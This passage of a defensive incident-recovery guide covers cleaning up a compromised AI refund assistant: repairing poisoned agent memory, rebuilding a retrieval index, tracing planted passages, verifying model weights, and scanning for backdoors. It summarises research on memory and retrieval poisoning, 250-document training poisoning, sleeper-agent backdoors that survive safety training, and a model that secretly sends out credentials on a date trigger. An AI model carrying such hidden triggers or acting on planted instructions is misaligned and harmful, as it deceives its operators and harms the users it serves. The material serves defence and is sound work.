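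The largest drop in the table is between retrieving the content and acting on it, so an agent may retrieve a planted note and ignore it. The note can still cause harm in another task, so a single harmless answer does not justify leaving it in memory.

For the repair test, the researchers gave the agent a second copy of each poisoned memory to clean, without telling it what the attacker had planted. A repair succeeded only if it removed or neutralised the malicious content and preserved all the good memories that the case required.

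| Result of the repair | Average share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Malicious content gone | 86.3% |
| All required good memories kept | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |

So the agent removed the poison but damaged good memories in 30.2% of the cases, and kept the good memories but left the poison behind in only 6.4%. Judging the repairs only by whether they removed the poison would make them look much more successful than they were.

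Success rates ranged from 21.2% to 93.3%, and the lowest and highest rates both came from setups using the same memory system, A-MEM. With A-MEM and the model GPT-5.5, the agent program OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of cases, while another program, Hermes, repaired 24.0%. A team can't predict its own result from the memory system or the model alone, so it should test the cleanup on a copy.

The researchers ran each case only once per configuration. A language model judged most of the results, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time. The agents also had a harder task than a team that has finished an audit and knows which entries to remove.

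A team can detect this kind of damage by comparing the store before and after the cleanup. If it approved 58 deletions but 71 entries are missing, it should restore the other 13. It should also check the text of the remaining entries, because an agent asked to clean its memory may rewrite notes as well as delete them.

### How little research covers recovery

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions affected by stored information, while 269 dealt with retrieving it and 200 with writing it. None reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it took.

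Ding and colleagues' survey is not a complete count of the field, but they deliberately searched for work on rollback and related subjects, so their figure is more likely to overstate the share of such work than understate it. The experiments by Uyar and by Wang and colleagues do measure success and cost, but only in small tests where the faulty entries were already known.

Research on attacks shows a similar gap. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 452 safeguards from 98 sources. It classifies 247 as prevention and only two as recovery, a category that includes logging, revocation and incident response. Memory cleanup and rollback belong to a separate "corrective" group of 14. Together, the recovery and corrective groups make up 3.5% of the safeguards. The exact split is uncertain because the two people who classified the safeguards initially agreed on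 the type 69% of the time.

### Choosing a recovery point when the start is uncertain

The date of the first harmful action is a poor guide to when the poisoning began. Truong-Le and colleagues found that 31 of 34 attacks on memory and document retrieval took effect only when an agent later retrieved the planted material.

In an example from *MemSecBench*, an agent reads a supplier's document on 30 May that contains an attacker's payment instruction, described as valid until 30 June. The agent saves the instruction without its end date. On 13 July, it follows the saved instruction and sends a payment to an obsolete account. Backups from 30 June and 12 July would both contain the instruction, so the team would need one made before the agent read the document, 44 days before the payment.

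The company assistant could have a similar problem. Suppose it has weekly backups from 1, 8 and 15 March as well as the one from 23 March, all stored where the agent could not reach them. The team first chose the 23 March backup because the malicious gateway started the next day. An employee then reports a wrong refund from 19 March. The logs show that the agent relied on a note written on 12 March, during a conversation with a staff account. That account had an unexplained login on 5 March.

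| Date | Event | What it means for the backups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Unexplained login to the staff account | The attacker could have planted notes from this day |
| 12 March | The agent writes the planted note | The backups of 15 and 23 March contain it |
| 19 March | The agent approves the wrong refund | The harm comes a week after the note |
| 24 March | The malicious gateway starts | The attacker gains another way to write to memory |
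| 27 March | The team stops all writes | No later entries need checking |

The backup of 8 March predates the known planted note but not the suspicious login, so it may contain something else the account planted between 5 and 8 March. The team can use it if complete logs show no conversations from that account on those days and no other suspicious activity. If the logs have a gap or show any such activity, the team should use the backup of 1 March, which predates both the note and the login.

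If the agent stores about 140 entries a day, restoring the older backup, from a week earlier, adds 980 entries to review, which would take about 16 hours at one minute each. If a planted note left in memory would lead to 200 hours of further investigation and corrections, the newer backup is the better choice only if its chance of containing one is below 16/200, or 8%. That chance is a guess, but a figure that low would be hard to defend with a week of logs missing.

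If the team can't tell from the logs when a note was planted, it can test older backups by loading each one into an isolated copy of the agent and asking the question that produced the wrong answer. With 32 nightly backups, the team can start near the middle and halve the range each time, so five rounds are enough to find the first backup that causes the failure. Each round needs several attempts, as in the audit's replays.

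This search shows only when the tested failure began, so it can miss a note on another subject that the attacker may have planted earlier. The test also has to reproduce the original conditions. In the supplier example, the saved payment rule could look correct in a test dated 15 June, because the document said the instruction was still valid on that date.

### Restoring the old copy and adding back later entries

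If the team restores the 1 March backup, it can still recover much of what the agent learned afterwards. It keeps the later entries in a separate store and adds back those that pass a check. A customer's preference for email can go back if the customer database confirms it, and a note that sets a refund rule must match the company's written policy. The team regenerates summaries from the approved notes instead of copying the old ones.

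Rollback is safer than selective deletion when many memory entries have no clear origin. Selective deletion leaves an entry in place unless somebody finds a reason to remove it, so a poisoned entry that nobody can trace may stay in memory. Rollback removes everything written after the restore point, and the team can then return the entries it has reason to keep. This protection is lost if the team returns them all to save time.

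A restored agent also lacks records of its recent actions. If the agent approved a genuine refund on 20 March, the memory from 1 March won't include it, and the agent might approve the same refund again. It should check the orders database before each payment. The team has to deal separately with refunds that the agent wrongly paid.

An old copy of the memory may not work with the current software. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure and keeping the earlier configuration, the tool versions and any steps needed to convert the memory format. The team should use these records to make the copy readable, without restoring a vulnerable gateway version or a revoked key.

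Selective deletion is better when the bad entries are few, their origins are clear and the software recorded what the agent derived from them. If the team had found only one planted note, from 25 March, and complete logs showed that no summary was based on it, rolling back three weeks would have discarded many good entries to remove one bad one.

Wiping makes sense when no backup predates the poisoning, or when the memory is a rolling summary that has mixed good and bad material from the start. It may also be the easiest repair for an agent whose useful information is stored elsewhere. For example, a refund assistant that can look up customers, orders and policies may need little of its old memory. The team still has to wipe summaries, caches and copies held by other agents, and keep an offline copy of everything as evidence.

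Whichever repair is used, the team should retest the agent on the questions it failed before, while it is still isolated. The team should repeat the test after the nightly summary program has run, because that program could write the planted rule back into memory from a surviving copy.

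## Checking document indexes, training data and model weights

Once the agent's memory is repaired, the team checks the document index, the cases used to train the refund model, and the files of every model the company runs. The agent stays suspended during these checks because a planted passage in the index could put a false note back into its memory.

### How a few planted passages change an answer

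The search returns a few passages, so a planted passage only has to rank among them and lead the model to the answer the attacker wants.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, planted five texts per target question in public collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The system they tested retrieved five texts at a time. Without defences, nine kinds of attack succeeded on 69–100% of the target questions. Five texts in 2.7 million is less than 0.0002% of the collection, so an auditor reading random passages would almost never find them.

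Some of the attacks produced false answers and others made the system refuse to answer, so the team should investigate unexplained refusals as well as wrong answers.

### Rebuilding the index from checked documents

Building a new index from the company's documents removes any changes the attacker made directly to the old one, including those the team would miss if it only deleted suspicious passages. These changes may include entries that match no document and passages that differ from the page they came from. The new index will still copy any false text in the documents, so most of the work is in checking them.

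Suppose the company has 40,000 documents, and the team has a backup of them from 1 March that the attacker could not reach. The earliest suspicious login was on 5 March.

1. Compare the documents with the backup. Here 39,100 are unchanged, 700 have changed and 200 are new. Another 30 have disappeared, and the team looks for a reason for each deletion, because an attacker might remove the page that contradicts a false one.

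2. Review the 900 changed or new documents. The team starts with edits by the compromised staff account, pages about refunds and payments, and the case summaries that the agent wrote. If nobody can confirm a change, the team uses the 1 March version or leaves the document out. Reviewers should read the text that the indexing program extracts, because a page can contain text that is invisible on screen.

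3. Check the embedding model and the indexing program. An altered embedding model could push the wrong passages to the top even if every document is genuine. The program should run from a rebuilt container, and the model's files need the hash check described below.

4. Build a new, empty index. Each entry should record which document it came from, along with that document's version and hash.

5. Compare the old index with the new one. If 14 old entries match no current or earlier document, somebody may have written them directly to the index. The team keeps them as evidence and searches the agent's memory for notes based on them.

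### Cached answers and saved embeddings

Some assistants save their answers and reuse them for similar questions, and AI gateways can do the same. A wrong answer about refunds, saved on 19 March, could still come back after the rebuild because the assistant would not search the new index for that question. The team should empty every answer cache. The only drawback is that answers will be slower and more expensive until the caches fill again.

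Indexing programs often save embeddings to avoid recomputing them for unchanged passages. If the attacker could write to that store, a saved embedding may no longer match its text. Recomputing all the embeddings is usually cheap. For example, 40,000 documents with ten passages each and 300 tokens (pieces of words) per passage contain 120 million tokens, which would cost $12 to embed at an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens.

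### Tracing a wrong answer to the planted text

A rebuild doesn't show which passage caused a wrong answer or how that passage got into the index. Zhang and colleagues developed a method for this called RAGOrigin, which starts from a question and the wrong answer to it.

1. Narrow the search. The program ranks all the texts by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five. It asks the model to answer from one group at a time, in order, and stops when only half of the groups tested have produced the wrong answer. If all the planted texts are in the top group, it stops after two groups, with ten texts to examine.

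2. Score each text. The score combines the text's similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and how likely that model is to give the wrong answer after reading only that text.

3. Split the texts into two clusters by score. The higher-scoring cluster contains the suspects, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts it examined and missed at most 1% of the planted ones. Removing the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

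An earlier method, from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), asks a language model to judge which texts are responsible. It worked well against attacks that planted a specific false answer, but against BadRAG, which causes refusals, it missed so many planted texts that the attack still succeeded 69–92% of the time after cleanup. Zhang and colleagues explain that instructions in the planted texts misled the model. A team that pastes suspect passages into a chatbot and asks which are malicious could be misled in the same way.

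RAGOrigin always splits the texts into two clusters, so it flags some as suspect even if nobody planted anything. Zhang and colleagues rule out ordinary mistakes by asking the model the same question without any documents. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the fault is probably in the model. This check correctly identified 97% of the ordinary errors in their tests. After a break-in, the same result could also mean that the attacker tampered with the model, so the team should check its weights and training data.

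The method also needs somebody to report a wrong answer, so it can't find passages planted for questions nobody has asked yet. An attacker could report correct answers as wrong to get good documents deleted, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend human review. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of RAG security, describes tracing methods as mainly diagnostic. For the company assistant, tracing can explain a known failure, but the rebuild is still necessary.

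A flagged passage may be mostly genuine, with only a few planted words. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) describe a program that searches for those words. It hides one passage at a time from the model, then single sentences and phrases, and reruns the question to see when the wrong answer disappears. They tested it on two question sets with five attacks and six models, and report that it best balanced finding the planted words with not flagging harmless ones.

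Cui and Liu warn that a planted phrase left in place may still work after the company re-indexes its documents. The safest repair for the assistant is to restore the whole page from an earlier version. The team can then search for the planted words in other pages, the agent's notes and the training cases.

This kind of tracing depends on logs from before the incident. For each answer, the company needs a record of the passages the system retrieved, the ones it put in the prompt, the full prompt and the model's reply.

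### Checking a downloaded model

Opening some model files can run code. Older files for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding data. Those instructions can call Python functions, so loading a malicious file can start a program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first defence against this.

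The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so reading a safetensors file doesn't run code from it. By default, recent versions of PyTorch also restrict what a pickle file can do, but a loading script can switch that protection off. Neither measure covers Python scripts that come with a model, so the team has to review those like any other program.

To check a downloaded model:

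1. Copy its files to a machine the attacker never reached, without loading the model. A hash calculated on a compromised host could be false.

2. Get the publisher's signed list of hashes for that exact version. The team checks the signature with a key from a source the attacker could not have changed.

3. Run `sha256sum -c <list>`. It should print "OK" for every file. The team also looks for files that aren't on the list, because the command ignores them.

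The check should cover settings and the chat template as well as the weights. The software adds the template's text around each user's message, so an attacker could hide an instruction there without changing the weights.

Many publishers don't sign their models. For an unsigned model, the team can compare the file's hash with one it recorded before the break-in and stored elsewhere. Comparing it with a fresh download gives weaker evidence, because somebody may have changed the publisher's copy too. If the company converted the model to a smaller format, the new file's hash won't match the original's. The simplest solution is to verify the original and convert it again.

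A matching hash, like a matching image digest, shows only that the file is unchanged, not that the model is safe. The publisher may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data or deliberately planted something in it.

If the hash doesn't match, the team can compare the weights with a known-good copy to see which ones differ. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats such comparisons as clues rather than proof of what caused a behaviour. The team can replace the file without first working out what the changes do.

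### Why about 250 poisoned documents can be enough

A matching hash doesn't show that a model trained in-house is clean if the attacker could reach its training data. If the data was poisoned, the company's own training job would have produced the poisoned model and recorded its hash, so the hash would still match.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) examines how much poisoned data such an attack needs. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

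The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the largest models, which trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the refund model's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Adding more genuine refund cases therefore can't be relied on to weaken the effect of planted ones.

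Checking a random sample is also unlikely to work. Suppose 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned and the team reads 10,000 of them. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 22%

That assumes reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise half, the chance of finding one falls to about 12%. Even perfect reviewers would need to read about 119,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding one, which would take almost 2,000 hours at one minute each.

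Provenance makes the search much easier. If the logs show that the attacker could write to only one folder of 20,000 documents, and all of the attacker's 250 documents are in it, a random check of 500 has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one. The team should then exclude the whole folder until it has checked every document, because the rest of the attacker's documents could still be there.

The figure of 250 comes from tests of one simple behaviour, so it is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues did not test more complex behaviours, such as an agent taking a harmful action, or check whether the backdoors would survive the further training that companies normally give a model before release.

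### Restoring, retraining or keeping the refund model

A model checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. The team can restore an earlier checkpoint, retrain the model, or test the current weights and keep them.

| Choice | When it makes sense | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a checkpoint | It predates the attacker's access, and its hash matches a record the attacker could not change | Poisoning from before that date |
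| Retrain | The team has a clean starting model and can check the data | Poisoned examples that reviewers overlook |
| Test and keep | No clean checkpoint exists, and retraining would take too long | Hidden behaviour that the tests don't trigger |

Suppose the company fine-tunes the refund model on the 20th of each month. The March version is suspect because someone may have been using the staff account from 5 March. Its training cases may include the refund that the agent wrongly approved on 19 March. The February version predates both, so the team restores it and loses one month of training.

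The team can retrain once it has checked the new cases. It should compare each decision with the orders database and the written refund policy, because the agent's record may contain the attacker's rule. It also has to restore the training scripts and settings from a reviewed revision, since an attacker who controlled the training job could have changed the model without touching the data.

Retraining a small model may take only a few hours, so there is little reason to keep a suspect version. A company that spent months training a large model has more reason to test it.

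### Searching the weights for a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour a model has learned to show only when its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which backdoors survived several standard kinds of safety training. One kind, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect.

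Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger using only the model's files.

1. Extract memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then records 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often repeat the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger.

2. Find fragments that recur in those outputs.

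3. Score each fragment as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from normal. It also changes the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the input influence each other, so that the rest of the prompt has little connection to the trigger.

4. Try the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts. If one changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

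The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed phrase and five of the six whose trigger produced insecure code. The researchers had made 45 of those 47 models themselves. None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

The scanner can search without being given the trigger or the behaviour, but its last step has to measure a particular kind of change. The researchers measured how similar the answers became in one test and how often the code had security flaws in the other. For the refund model, the team would need to add its own measure, such as how often a candidate trigger turns a refusal into an approval.

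Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to it. The test didn't use the full scanner, but it suggests that some triggers may not appear in the extracted text. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

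A tester may be able to activate a backdoor without the exact trigger. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, parts of the trigger often worked, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words could also activate a backdoor. But the fine-tuned models in Souly and colleagues' study mostly didn't respond to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a team can't rely on similar phrases to reveal a backdoor.

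Tests of models that control agents must record actions as well as answers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a model that made an extra tool call to send out credentials, but only when the system date was in 2026. A team can run the same tasks with different system dates and compare the tool calls.

Other scanners can raise too many alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested one on three backdoored models and five clean ones, scanning the clean ones without a known-good model for comparison. The scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them but no harmful action.

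A clean scan should lower the team's estimate of the risk, but by how much depends on which backdoors the scanner can detect. Suppose the team starts with a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of backdoors with no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance is:

0.1 × 0.12 / (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9) ≈ 1.3%

If the scanner can't detect half of the plausible backdoors, its detection rate falls to 44%, and a clean result still leaves about a 6% chance that the model has a backdoor. Using the March refund model isn't worth that risk when a clean February version is available.

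### Why removing a backdoor is less certain than retraining

Some methods try to remove a backdoor without starting again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal in the models tested, even when the researchers did not know the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal signals to encourage the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave properly anyway. *From Poisoned to Aware* (ICML 2026) instead trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger, which defenders can use against the backdoor.

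Removing only the internal features that recognise a trigger may not remove the behaviour it sets off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop it.

Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training for at least 1,700 steps, the language-switching attack succeeded less often, but the decline was slow and varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They don't say how many steps it would take before a team could consider a model clean.

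If a company has to keep a suspect model, it can monitor the model for backdoor behaviour during use. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal signals to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. They may work less well on another kind of model, or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade them.

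### Tracing adapters, merged models and caches

Replacing the March refund model doesn't remove other models made from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* names adapters as one place where an earlier influence can persist, and it finds little evidence on how to repair anything derived from them. The team therefore has to list everything made with the suspect model or its training data.

| Derived item | How the problem can carry over | What to do |
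|---|---|---|
| Adapter, a small set of weight changes loaded on top of a model | It may have learned the behaviour from poisoned cases and bring it to a clean model | Retrain it from a clean model and checked data |
| Converted or compressed copy | It contains nearly the same weights under a different hash | Delete it and convert the clean version |
| Merged model, which combines the weights of several models | Some or all of the behaviour may survive the merge | Merge again without the suspect model |
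| Model trained on the suspect model's answers | It can learn the same wrong decisions | Remove those answers and retrain |
| Answer cache | It can return the suspect model's old answers | Empty it |
| Prompt cache, which saves a model's partly processed inputs | It holds calculations made with the suspect weights | Empty it, including any copy on disk |

Comparing hashes alone won't find most models derived from a suspect model, because converting, merging or further training a model produces new files with new hashes. The team should search training logs and scripts for the suspect model's name, file path and hash, then repeat the search for each derived model it finds. For example, the payroll chatbot's model might have been made by merging the suspect March refund model with another model, even though the attacker never reached the chatbot's servers.

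The search also has to cover models trained on a suspect model's output. If the company used 3,000 of the refund model's answers to train a customer email assistant, that assistant is suspect even though it contains none of the refund model's weights. If the company made a model after 5 March and has no record of how, the team should keep that model out of service until it can rebuild it from known sources.

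## Testing the rebuilt system and returning it to service

The company now has rebuilt containers, new keys, a repaired memory, a new document index and the February refund model, but nobody has run them together. In their guide for NIST, Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations fix the root causes of an incident before putting a restored system into production, and work with each system's owner to confirm that it operates normally. The staff who handle refunds should therefore help to test the assistant.

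### Conditions for reopening

SANS asks security teams whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their software, or only say that they had found no evidence of tampering. A digest that matches a protected record is strong evidence against tampering, but the value of a search that finds nothing depends on how thorough the search was. For each condition, the table lists evidence that meets it and weaker evidence that a hurried team might accept.

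| Condition | Evidence that meets it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's route in no longer works | A harmless repeat of the attack fails on the rebuilt system but works on an isolated copy of the old one | A new version number |
| The right containers are running | Every container's `imageID` matches the recorded digest | The right tag |
| The old keys no longer work | The issuer refuses each old key and accepts a new one in the same test | "Revoked" in a console |
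| The agent's state is clean | Every changed entry has a recorded decision, and the agent can't retrieve the removed ones | A search for suspicious words |
| The index comes from checked documents | Every entry names an approved document, with its version and hash | Correct answers to a few questions |
| The model weights are known-good | Every file matches a hash recorded before the break-in or signed by the publisher | A clean backdoor scan |
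| Logs and alerts work | A marked test request appears in every log, and a test alert reaches the person on call | An empty list of alerts |
| The team can stop the agent | In a timed drill, the agent loses access to every tool | A stop button that nobody has tried |

In the running example, the attacker used an unpinned LiteLLM download and possibly a staff account. To test the download, the team changes one character of a hash in a copy of the lock file and starts a build, which should stop with an error. The team also tries the staff account's old password and saved sessions, which should fail. If the attacker had used LiteLLM's test addresses, the team would send a harmless request to those addresses with a low-privilege key, and the gateway should refuse it.

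An attacker may still have other ways in after the team closes the known route. In March, Dholakia and Jaff reported that LiteLLM had checked its gateway for attacks that need no login. LiteLLM later fixed a login bypass that worked only when a deployment met three conditions. A general review can easily miss a flaw like that, so the team should test the gateway with the company's own settings.

Digests need checking more than once. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise*, attackers pointed the Trivy scanner's `latest` tag back at a malicious image at 03:26 UTC on 20 March, less than seven hours after the maintainers' first cleanup. Automatically comparing digests after every restart and upgrade would detect such a change.

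For the last condition, RockCyber's *The AI incident recovery readiness audit* (2026), a security consultant's guide, recommends measuring the time from detecting a problem to proving that the agent can't act through any of its tools. Stopping the agent's container may take seconds, but a job the agent has already queued in another system could still run.

The company can reopen the system in stages. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations may suspend too much if they can't tell how far an AI incident has spread. If 12 memory entries are still unresolved, for example, the assistant can reopen without them, but a stolen key that still works is a reason to wait. The UK's Department for Education advises schools to put confidence in a system's integrity ahead of speed and to get written assurance from an outside IT supplier.

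### Replaying the incident

The team next tests an isolated copy of the rebuilt assistant, connected to dummy tools, with the questions that led to wrong refunds. Because answers vary between runs, Microsoft recommends sustained testing under varied conditions instead of a single pass.

Suppose a planted note caused a wrong refund in 30% of attempts. If the note were still there, a single replay would look clean 70% of the time, but ten replays would all look clean only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10). The team should also run the replays on an isolated copy of the compromised assistant. If that copy never fails, the test hasn't recreated the original conditions, so a pass on the rebuilt assistant isn't evidence of a repair.

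Some replays should use different wording, customers and system dates. Otherwise, a filter that blocks one exact phrase could pass every test. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends such filters for the first hours of a response but not as a lasting repair.

### Comparing ordinary work with earlier results

A repair can remove the attacker's changes and still make the assistant perform worse. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends measuring and documenting a repaired model's performance before it returns to production. To compare, the company needs results from before 5 March that were stored where the attacker could not change them.

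Suppose the old assistant handled 188 of 200 saved tasks correctly, and the rebuilt one handles 181. Its results are worse on eleven tasks and better on four. If the rebuild had made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time, so the totals are inconclusive.

Reading the 15 changed answers is more useful than looking at the overall score, which fell by only 3.5 percentage points. If nine of the 11 new errors concern late orders, the team may have missed a planted rule. The errors could also come from the February model's missing month of training. The team can check this by running the same tasks with that model and an empty memory.

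### What 300 clean tests can show

If the assistant's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests is (1 − *p*)^300. For a failure rate of 1%:

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

An assistant with a failure rate above 1% has a more than 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 tests. If it passes them all, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so passing all of 30 tests gives a limit of about 10%, and a limit of 0.1% requires passing about 3,000.

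Even 1% could be too high. If the assistant answers 400 refund questions a day, that rate would mean four wrong answers a day.

Repeating the same questions doesn't give independent tests. If the assistant always answers a given question the same way, asking 60 questions five times each counts as only 60 tests, and the limit rises to about 5%. If a test fails, the team should fix the cause and draw new questions, because a repair could correct the answers to the old questions without fixing the wider fault.

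The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose a hidden trigger phrase makes the refund model approve any request, and the phrase appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary questions. A random sample of 300 questions has a 0.3% chance of including it. The average failure rate would be tiny, but an attacker who knew the phrase could use it in every request. The team therefore needs known-good weights even if the model passes the tests.

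RockCyber describes a similar problem at Amazon that involved no attacker. Amazon's engineers found that a recruiting model marked down CVs containing the word "women's". They removed the terms they could find but couldn't establish that no others remained, and they eventually abandoned the project.

### Returning in stages

Companies often release ordinary software by sending a small share of traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. Here the old version is compromised, so staff have to handle the rest of the users' questions themselves.

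The figures below are an example. A company would choose its own based on how much harm a wrong action could do and how many questions its staff can handle.

| Stage | Who uses the assistant | What the agent may do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 volunteers | Search policies and read orders | After two working days without an unexplained alert |
| 2 | 5% of refund questions, then 25% | Also draft refunds for an employee to approve | After 300 drafts without a serious error |
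| 3 | 25% | Also save notes and pay refunds up to $50 | After two weeks, once staff have reviewed every note that sets a rule |
| 4 | 25%, then everyone | Also pay larger refunds, up to the old limit | When the watch period ends |

The company would need 15 days to collect 300 drafts at 5% of 400 questions a day, or three days at 25%. The larger share is reasonable once the first drafts look sound, because an employee still approves every payment. Changing the share of traffic and the agent's permissions at different times makes it easier to find the cause of a new fault.

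Approval helps only if the employee can see the order record and the written policy, because a planted note could distort the agent's summary of the case as well as its decision. Before the agent starts saving notes again, the team should make a protected backup of the clean memory, so that a later rollback loses days of notes instead of weeks.

After a full credential reset and an outside review, itaysk (2026) announced in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* that the Trivy project would also resume normal operation gradually. The project started with the data on known flaws that its scanner uses.

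### When to step back

Before reopening the assistant, the team should agree on the conditions for reducing the agent's permissions or closing the assistant again. Microsoft recommends giving each stage of a repair an owner and written criteria for entering and leaving it, and the same practice suits a staged return to service.

| What the team sees | What it may mean | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An old key works, or a container has an unknown digest | The recovery missed something, or the attacker is back | Cut network access and copy the evidence again |
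| A machine inside the company tries to reach the attacker's server | A leftover program is still running | Isolate the machine and search the others for the same program |
| Somebody tries an old key and fails | The attacker or a forgotten program still has a copy | Stay at the current stage and trace the source |
| The agent uses a note or passage that the team removed | A copy survived in a cache or summary | Suspend the agent and find the copy |
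| The agent drafts or pays a wrong refund | The model made an ordinary mistake, or a planted rule remains | Require approval for every refund and replay the case |
| Logs stop arriving | The team can't see what the agent is doing | Return to read-only tools until the logs work |

An unexplained change can also come from an ordinary software fault. In July 2026, a bug in two LiteLLM versions disrupted prompt caching for some Claude Code users. Their requests still succeeded, but their daily spending rose two- to threefold. A company that saw this just after a rebuild might suspect a stolen key. Comparing the provider's request count with the gateway's log would also help in this case, because the bug raises the cost of each request without widening the gap between the two counts.

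### How long to watch

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a security firm, recommends monitoring connections to the attacker's addresses for 30 days after a cleanup. Recent incidents suggest that 30 days is a sensible period for close monitoring, but that some checks need to continue for longer.

The attackers behind the malicious Trivy releases came back twice, each time after an incomplete cleanup. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), they first returned 18 days after the incomplete key rotation of 1 March. They returned again on 22 March, three days after the maintainers removed the first malicious releases, and published some of Aqua's internal code.

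The malicious Trivy release also installed a background service like the one in the LiteLLM packages. The attackers' server sent it only a harmless video link on 20 March but was sending a working malicious program by 22 March, so a team that had stopped monitoring on 21 March would have missed the change.

A 30-day watch would have covered all of these events, but it would have ended more than three months before an attacker used the LiteLLM key that leaked in May. Somebody came back in all of these cases, so they can't show how often attackers return after a cleanup.

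For the company assistant, the team could review the following every day until 30 days after the agent regains its full permissions:

- running digests, new accounts, scheduled jobs and outgoing connections
- the provider's request count compared with the gateway's log
- the share of refunds the agent approves, and how often it refuses to answer
- new memory entries that set rules for other people's requests
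- complaints and corrections from staff

After that, automatic alerts on old keys, unknown digests and the attacker's addresses can stay on indefinitely because they need little attention.

Decoy keys are also worth adding. They have no legitimate use, so any attempt to use one should produce an alert. SANS reports that Hugging Face's team said it should have had such traps. SANS argues that decoys work well against attacking agents, which try everything they find, whereas a careful human might leave a suspicious key alone.

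Nelson and colleagues advise an organisation to declare recovery complete once it meets set criteria, and to write a report on the incident. The company's criteria could be 30 days without an unexplained alert and a decision on every unresolved memory entry. Staff should also have removed each emergency measure or made it permanent. Otherwise, a filter added in the first hour could still be blocking legitimate questions a year later.

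### How long recent recoveries took

LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes a one-week pause in releases after the March attack. During the pause, the company completed a forensic review, rebuilt its release system and checked its code. On 27 March, three days after the attack, LiteLLM published hashes for verified older versions, so users could rebuild from those instead of waiting for the new release on 30 March.

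By 16 July, three days after the last recorded attacker action, Hugging Face had rebuilt its compromised hosts and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run, but it had only begun replacing secrets more widely. Aqua Security was still finishing its investigation on 1 April, 13 days after the malicious Trivy releases.

These periods cover different amounts of work, so they don't give a typical recovery time. Neither LiteLLM's release note nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives staff hours or rebuilding costs. A company can get more useful figures by timing its own rehearsals.

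### Setting recovery targets

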